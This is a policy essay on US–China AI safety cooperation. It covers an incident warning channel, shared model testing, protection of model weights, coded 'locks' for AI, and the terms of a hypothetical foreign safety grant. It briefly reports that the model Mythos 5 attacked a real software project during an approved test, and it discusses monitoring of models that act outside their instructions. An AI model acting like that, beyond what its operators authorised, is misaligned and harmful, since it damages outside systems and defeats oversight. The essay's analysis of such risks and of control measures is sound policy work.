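In 2024 a large American delegation met Chinese delegates in Switzerland to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegates treated the concern as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

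Mythos revived the talks because its abilities alarmed both governments. In September 2026 officials discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement. But American officials announced plans for a channel for each country to warn the other of a dangerous incident, and the two sides agreed to keep talking.

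The sender of such a warning fully controls what it discloses. Another part of the plan is closer to assistance. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American and Russian weapons laboratories once exchanged methods in much the same way.

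A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what should trigger it. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese website but did little damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.

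Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, a government might not learn of an incident and so couldn't tell the other about it. Russia's space agency had the same problem with the missile fuel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This agreement limits each country's own conduct rather than offering help to the other. No written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only Xi's broader remark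 that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China had brought up export controls as soon as the 2024 talks began. This time the public accounts give no sign that it made the incident channel depend on them, though the channel will not be tested until one government has an accident that it would prefer to hide.

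### The arrangements compared

| | Mythos access for defenders | AISI's tests of American models | Research grants | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Assistance at first, now mostly sale | Assistance | Assistance, though the researchers rarely control the hazard | Diplomacy |
| Who pays? | Anthropic through credits, then the users | The British government; developers supply access | Governments, companies and charities | Each government would bear its own costs |
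| Who chooses recipients? | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Developer and AISI by agreement; reportedly also the White House | The funds' own selection processes | The two governments chose each other |
| Who sees results? | The user; usually Anthropic too, through retained data | AISI and the developer; the public sees what they publish | Depends on the grant agreement | The receiving government, as far as the sender discloses |
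| Who bears liability? | Anthropic's announcements leave this open | No public rule for harm to outsiders | Depends on the grant agreement | No public rule |
| Who can stop it? | Anthropic, the user or the US government | Either side; the US government may be able to delay it | The funder, within the grant's terms | Either government |
| Public dispute over control | White House objections in April, the June order, ENISA's long wait | Mythos 5.1 in September | None apparent | None apparent over the channel; an older quarrel over chip controls |

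## Dividing the decisions in an offer to a foreign AI developer or state

American and Chinese officials plan to warn each other about AI accidents, but neither government pays for safety work in the other country's laboratories. A donor that wanted to pay for such work would first have to decide what it could safely share. Some methods that make an AI model safer also make it more capable, and sharing others would show a rival how the donor protects its own systems.

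### What rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether cooperation in each of four areas of work might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | What the partners would do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | An inspector sees the security systems, or a partner hides a backdoor (a secret way in) in the tools |
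| Protocols | Agree on written procedures, definitions of an incident and security standards | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | A partner uses them to build more powerful or harmful systems |
| Evaluation | Develop or run tests of what models can do | Methods that bring out a model's full ability also help to improve it |

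Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are the easier areas. A verifier needs to learn only whether a claim is true. If a developer names the data it used to train a model, for example, the verifier can confirm or refute this without searching for anything else. Protocols mostly put into writing what both sides already know.

The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for limited inspection. Under it, countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty limits how much detail the sensors may record, and the host country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. An AI developer could similarly examine a donor's test software and then run it on the developer's own machines.

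The ranking covers danger but not usefulness, and some of the safest work was far from ready in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues call formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, "severely underdeveloped" for language models. Methods for checking how much computing power a developer had used were also at an early stage. A donor could therefore fund verification research long before being able to rely on the results.

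Opinions differ most about evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests that the United States and China exchange methods of red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) for biological and chemical weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects to have an exchange with China on testing. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Partners could reduce this danger by exchanging procedures, such as how long testers should keep trying, while keeping the most sensitive test questions secret.

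Protecting model weights is probably the best place to start. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that would let an outsider check the protection without seeing the weights, while each developer keeps its security measures confidential. The US and Chinese governments have shown some interest in this problem. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

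### Sharing procedures and experience

A more cautious approach would avoid most technical cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of safety work that could help a rival:

- Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology.
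- A test of a model's hacking ability can also help to train that ability.
- Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips.

RAND instead suggests sharing procedures for managing risk, definitions of dangerous thresholds, and lessons from running a public safety institute. The United States could also learn from China, whose three AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting in January 2025, when American policymakers were still discussing it. Such an exchange would be less one-sided than the aid that Russia came to resent.

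One objection is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. However, unsafe Chinese models could harm Americans during those months. RAND's reply is therefore strongest for methods that add much more to a model's ability than to its safety.

American officials would also need a Chinese counterpart to talk to. RAND noted that China had no official national safety institute but thought other Chinese institutions could fill the role. A few months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

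China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the two sides may still mean different things by "safety". A column in Jewish World Review reports that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and adds that Chinese officials still need persuading that AI safety is not a way of holding their country back. The Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own practice and the two share information about selected threats and methods. This requires less agreement than a joint programme, but neither side would learn much about whether the other had improved.

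### A lock for AI

Some researchers compare AI safety tools with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. An AI version might stop a model from running, or from doing dangerous work, until an authorised person approves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz notes that Jeffrey Ding's findings about complexity and trust are relevant to whether rivals could share such a lock.

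RAND uses the nuclear locks to argue that American and Chinese experts should start meeting now. It attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier engagement. The events of the early 1960s are weak evidence for this, because one public speech was enough to pass on the idea. The laboratory exchanges with Russia in the 1990s support RAND's argument better.

The difference between these cases helps show what a donor could share without much trust. A rule that two employees must approve any copying of model weights is simple enough to explain in a speech. A tamper-proof chip that blocks unapproved models would require engineers to work together for a long time, and it would revive Pakistan's fear of a secret "kill switch". Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, which could make a hidden backdoor less likely.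 This might be easier for AI than for warheads, because engineers can publish the design of a safeguard without publishing the model it protects.

A nuclear lock is part of the weapon, so anyone who steals the weapon still has to defeat the lock. Someone who copies a model's weights can run them on other machines and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An equivalent lock for AI therefore has to prevent the copying or be part of every chip that could run the model.

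A code also can't help once authorised people have started the model. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test its operators had approved. A code would protect against thieves and disobedient employees, but someone would still have to monitor what the model did once it was running.

### A hypothetical offer

Suppose a government offers $200 million over three years to an AI developer in another country. The government allocates $90 million to protecting model weights, $70 million to testing for dangerous abilities, and $40 million to staff who watch for misuse and for models acting outside their instructions.

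Such an offer is more plausible between friendly countries than between the United States and China. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. But the same decisions would arise in either case, and each could go to the donor, the recipient, both together or a third party.

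| Decision | Donor | Recipient | Both together | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chooses the work that worries it most | Chooses the work, perhaps including work it had already planned | Agree on a list and on any changes | A fund's committee approves the plan |
| Supplier | Sends its own contractors | Hires local firms | Choose from an agreed list | An outside body certifies products |
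| Tester | Sends its public institute | Uses its own staff | Run two separate tests | An independent laboratory runs the tests |
| Access to results | Receives the full record | Releases what it chooses | Agree on what each will see | The laboratory keeps the data and reports a verdict |
| Failed test | Suspends payment | Decides whether to release the model | Delay release until both are satisfied | A panel decides whether the model failed |
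| Liability | Sets the terms under its own law | Sets the terms under its own law | Agree on a division and a limit | Arbitrators settle disputes |
| Exit | Stops when it wants | Leaves when it wants | Give notice and finish some tasks | A trustee pays out money already promised |

### Scope and suppliers

Joint control over the scope of the work seems better than control by either side alone. The developer knows its own weaknesses best, but if it sets the scope, it may charge the donor for security it was going to buy anyway. If the donor decides, it may leave out work the recipient considers essential, as the Pentagon did when it dropped part of Russia's missile oxidiser from the work it would fund. The agreement should describe specific tasks, such as finding out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because "safety" is too vague.

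Both sides also need to agree on whether the developer will publish its models' weights. If it does, anyone can copy them, and the $90 million protects nothing. The Pentagon built its fuel plant without a Russian promise to deliver any fuel. Here, the developer should name in advance the models it will keep private and tell the donor as soon as its plans change, so that the donor can stop paying for protection that no longer helps.

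Contractors from the donor's country would learn where the weights are and who can reach them. A recipient could reasonably worry that the contractors would pass this information to their government's spies. The developer therefore has a strong case for choosing its own security firms, if their products meet a published standard. The two sides could also take apart randomly chosen copies of each device, as with the instruments for measuring plutonium.

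Computing power needs tighter control because a developer can use machines bought for testing to train a new model. The donor could help by giving assistance in kind, such as paying for time on a cloud service whose operator can check roughly what kind of work its customers are doing. This would be harder for tests involving the developer's most secret models, which the developer might refuse to move to someone else's computers.

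The developer should hire the monitoring staff because those staff would see customers' data and the company's internal work. The donor could verify that the posts were filled and that staff had the authority to raise an alarm, but measuring how effective the staff were would be much harder than counting them.

### Testing and access to results

A developer that tests its own model has the best access but also the strongest reason to pass it. A public institute from the donor's country is more independent, but the developer can exclude it, as Anthropic excluded the UK AI Security Institute from testing Mythos 5.1. Joint testing avoids relying on one side, though the result depends heavily on what happens when the testers disagree.

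Suppose each of two teams has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing a safe model. If their errors are independent, the rules have these effects:

| Rule | Chance of missing a dangerous ability | Chance of failing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One team tests alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either team can fail the model | 4% | 19% |
| Both teams must agree to fail it | 36% | 1% |

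Under joint control, the donor will probably prefer to let either team fail the model, while the developer will prefer to require both teams to agree before it fails. A compromise is to let either team demand a second round of testing. The figures are too optimistic because two teams that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes.

A third party might settle disagreements. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes modelling joint safety research on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The institute is a good precedent for research on shared problems, but a laboratory that tests commercial models would have to handle far more sensitive material. It would also need its own experts so that it didn't depend on the developer for the information it was supposed to judge.

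The full test results could themselves be dangerous. A report on how a model broke into a bank's computers would help criminals and might help the donor's intelligence agencies. But a single pass or fail would give the donor little warning of new dangers. The donor could instead receive a pass or fail for each type of danger, with a short explanation of any failure, and an immediate warning if other people's systems were at risk. The developer would keep the detailed record, and an agreed third party could inspect it if the donor suspected a false report.

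If the recipient complained, as Zimbabwe did, that only one side had to share, the donor could have its own developers give the same kinds of results to the recipient's testers. A donor government might not have the power to require this, and its companies might refuse.

### When a model fails

The donor can suspend payment but cannot stop a foreign company from releasing a model. Suppose the donor ties $50 million to passing the tests, and a month's delay would cost the developer $80 million in sales. If only money matters, the developer will release the model and lose the $50 million. To make a one-month delay worthwhile, the donor would have to tie at least $80 million to the tests, or 40 per cent of the $200 million offer. The developer is more likely to accept the delay if it also fears an accident or a loss of customers.

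If the donor stopped paying for weight protection because a model had failed a test, the failed model would be easier to steal. The US freeze of 2002 likewise withheld money meant to reduce a danger. The donor should therefore suspend only payments tied to the release, such as a bonus for passing, and keep paying for protection.

Before testing starts, the two sides could agree on what counts as failure and how long the developer has to fix it. If they disagreed about a result, a panel could decide whether the model had failed. The developer would still make the final decision on release, unless its own government had the power to intervene. Governments therefore need to be involved even when the recipient is a company. For example, the Pentagon's contract for the rocket motor plant was of little use without the cooperation of the region that controlled the land.

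A developer would rarely grant joint control over release for $200 million, because that would give a foreign government a veto over its main product. A duty to give the donor several weeks' notice before releasing a model that failed testing would restrict the developer less and still give others time to prepare.

### Liability and exit

A security contractor might leave a weakness that lets someone steal the model's weights. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a developer might spend up to $1 billion on computing for one training run by 2027. If outside contractors increased the chance of losing such a model by five percentage points, the developer's expected loss would be $50 million, or a quarter of the grant. The developer would have good reason to refuse the contractors or demand compensation.

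The donor would not want to pay for all the harm a model caused after passing its tests. A sensible division would leave the developer liable for harm from releasing its model and make the donor liable, up to an agreed limit, for leaks by its own staff. Anyone who deliberately caused harm should lose protection from liability, as in the later agreements with Russia. Disputes could go to arbitration, as under the European donors' protocol of 2003.

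The agreement needs a separate rule for harm to outsiders, because an AI agent on a test computer can damage systems in any country, while a nuclear accident mainly injures people near the site. The rule should specify who pays outsiders first, leaving the donor and developer to dispute their shares afterwards. A common fund or insurance would protect victims better than a promise from a small company that might go bankrupt.

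Both sides should be free to leave, since a state or company is less likely to accept the controls if it cannot leave. But the umbrella agreement's 90 days' notice may be too short to replace monitoring staff and too long if a partner is stealing secrets. The contract could allow immediate suspension of access for a security breach and require a longer notice period for ending payments. The developer would keep the equipment and any software needed to run it, and both sides would still have to protect what they had learned.

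A trustee could hold the last six months of staff wages so that a new government in the donor's country could not suddenly stop them. This would make the promise more reliable but weaken the donor's threat to stop paying. The trustee would also need clear authority to spend the money, or it could go unused, as the Amazon Fund's did.

### Trading AI benefits for safety commitments

A donor could offer access to useful AI instead of cash. Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit sharing: resources such as computing power, access to finished models, and part of the profits from AI. A state might receive these in return for following safety rules. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", adapts the American "Atoms for Peace" programme. According to Hatz, member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit non-members' access to essential inputs.

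Benefit sharing might also persuade a state to stay out of a race to build the most powerful systems. Suppose a state values winning at 100, has a 30 per cent chance of winning and must spend 10 to compete. Competing is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If the leading state promises it benefits worth 30 for staying out, it should accept only if it thinks the chance of receiving them is at least two-thirds.

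The form of the benefit also affects whether the other state has reason to accept. If the leader first shares technology that raises that state's chance of winning to 50 per cent, competing becomes worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, which is more than even a completely reliable promise of 30. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which some kinds of sharing intensify a race in this way. Money or access to a finished model may therefore be safer to offer than the means of building a rival one, though money can also pay for research.

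The recipient has reason to doubt the promise. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. No court can make a state share its AI profits, and a leader can cut off access to a model at any time. Paying in stages would help both sides, because each could stop after a small loss if the other broke its word.

A state may want power as well as benefits if it has to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. It might ask for a vote on when the leader deploys its most powerful systems, or for technology that the leader could not take back. Such a concession would be more convincing than annual payments, but much harder for the leader to accept. A vote could lose its value if the leader later became strong enough to ignore it. Russia left the centre for former weapons scientists despite having an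 equal vote, so a formal share of power doesn't guarantee that a recipient will stay either.

Some American strategists see AI exports as a way to win concessions. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) calls this a strategy of leverage. It falls between a strategy of control, which limits the best technology to close allies, and a strategy of diffusion, which spreads American products quickly. Supporters of control warn that a foreign government could steal models from a data centre on its territory or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Supporters of diffusion reply that countries denied American technology will turn to China.

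### The charge of coercion

Poorer countries could find it hard to refuse such a bargain. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways it could become coercive. A leading state might restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for promises. Or it might provide the technology on good terms until hospitals and ministries depended on it, then threaten to withdraw access.

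A useful test is whether a country or developer can refuse the offer without ending up worse off than if nobody had made it. A new grant of $200 million passes, because a developer that refuses it keeps everything it had. An offer to lift a restriction fails if the donor imposed the restriction only to gain bargaining power. The recent American health agreements are harder to judge, because the result depends on whether African governments were entitled to expect the earlier aid to continue.

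Safety rules can cause resentment even when they are justified. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also drawn lasting complaints about inequality, though states without nuclear weapons accepted it partly for their own security.

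Dennis and colleagues want the countries that would receive AI benefits to help design the terms. They also suggest starting with less risky help, such as digital infrastructure and AI tools for narrow uses like health care or farming. Longer notice before a cut-off and the freedom to use other suppliers would weaken later threats. These protections reduce the donor's leverage, so a donor that refuses all of them gives the recipient some reason to suspect its motives.

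### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many critics think that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare usefully. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the development, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a file. Hatz replies that these differences can make a comparison valuable, because it can show in advance that a method will not work. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a nuclear agreement.

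**Rich recipients may not need the money.** Russia became less willing to accept American controls as it grew richer, and some AI investors are already rich. Saudi Arabia put $400 million into the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, Winter-Levy reports, which is twice the hypothetical grant. A donor could instead offer expertise, early warning of attacks or access to its market. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* suggests requiring foreign open models to pass American safety certification before companies in the United States host them. This would give rich developers a reason to cooperate, but it would be regulation and could easily look like protectionism. Cash may still suit smaller developers, whose security could be weak even if their models are powerful.

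**Safety help can increase use.** American officials worried that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. RAND makes a similar argument about AI, comparing safety tools to seatbelts and brakes that let someone drive faster. If a model becomes more reliable, its owner might start trusting it to run a weapons system or a power grid. Refusing all help is not clearly safer, because the owner may use an unreliable model anyway. The donor can reduce the problem by paying for work that adds little to a model's usefulness, such as protecting its weights, and by asking what the developer plans to do with a model it trusts more.

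**Software changes quickly.** A test result may be of little use in judging the next version of a model, whereas a destroyed missile stays destroyed. Anthropic introduced three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. At that rate, a developer would produce about 18 versions in three years, leaving roughly $3.9 million of the $70 million test budget for each. The donor could save money by testing minor changes lightly and major ones fully, as long as the developer did not decide alone which changes were minor. Paying for a permanent testing team would also be better than paying for a fixed number of tests.

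**The developer is subject to its own government.** American officials cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without needing the foreign users' consent. China requires tests before companies release consumer AI products, and these requirements are stronger than any in the United States, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. A developer's government could forbid the company to share results with a foreign donor, or demand the donor's test methods for itself.

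An agreement between the two governments could settle these questions before any money moved, much as the umbrella agreement settled taxes and legal claims for Nunn-Lugar. It would take longer to negotiate than a private contract, and either government could still break it. But a donor that signed only with the company would have no promise from the company's government, the one party that could stop the whole project.
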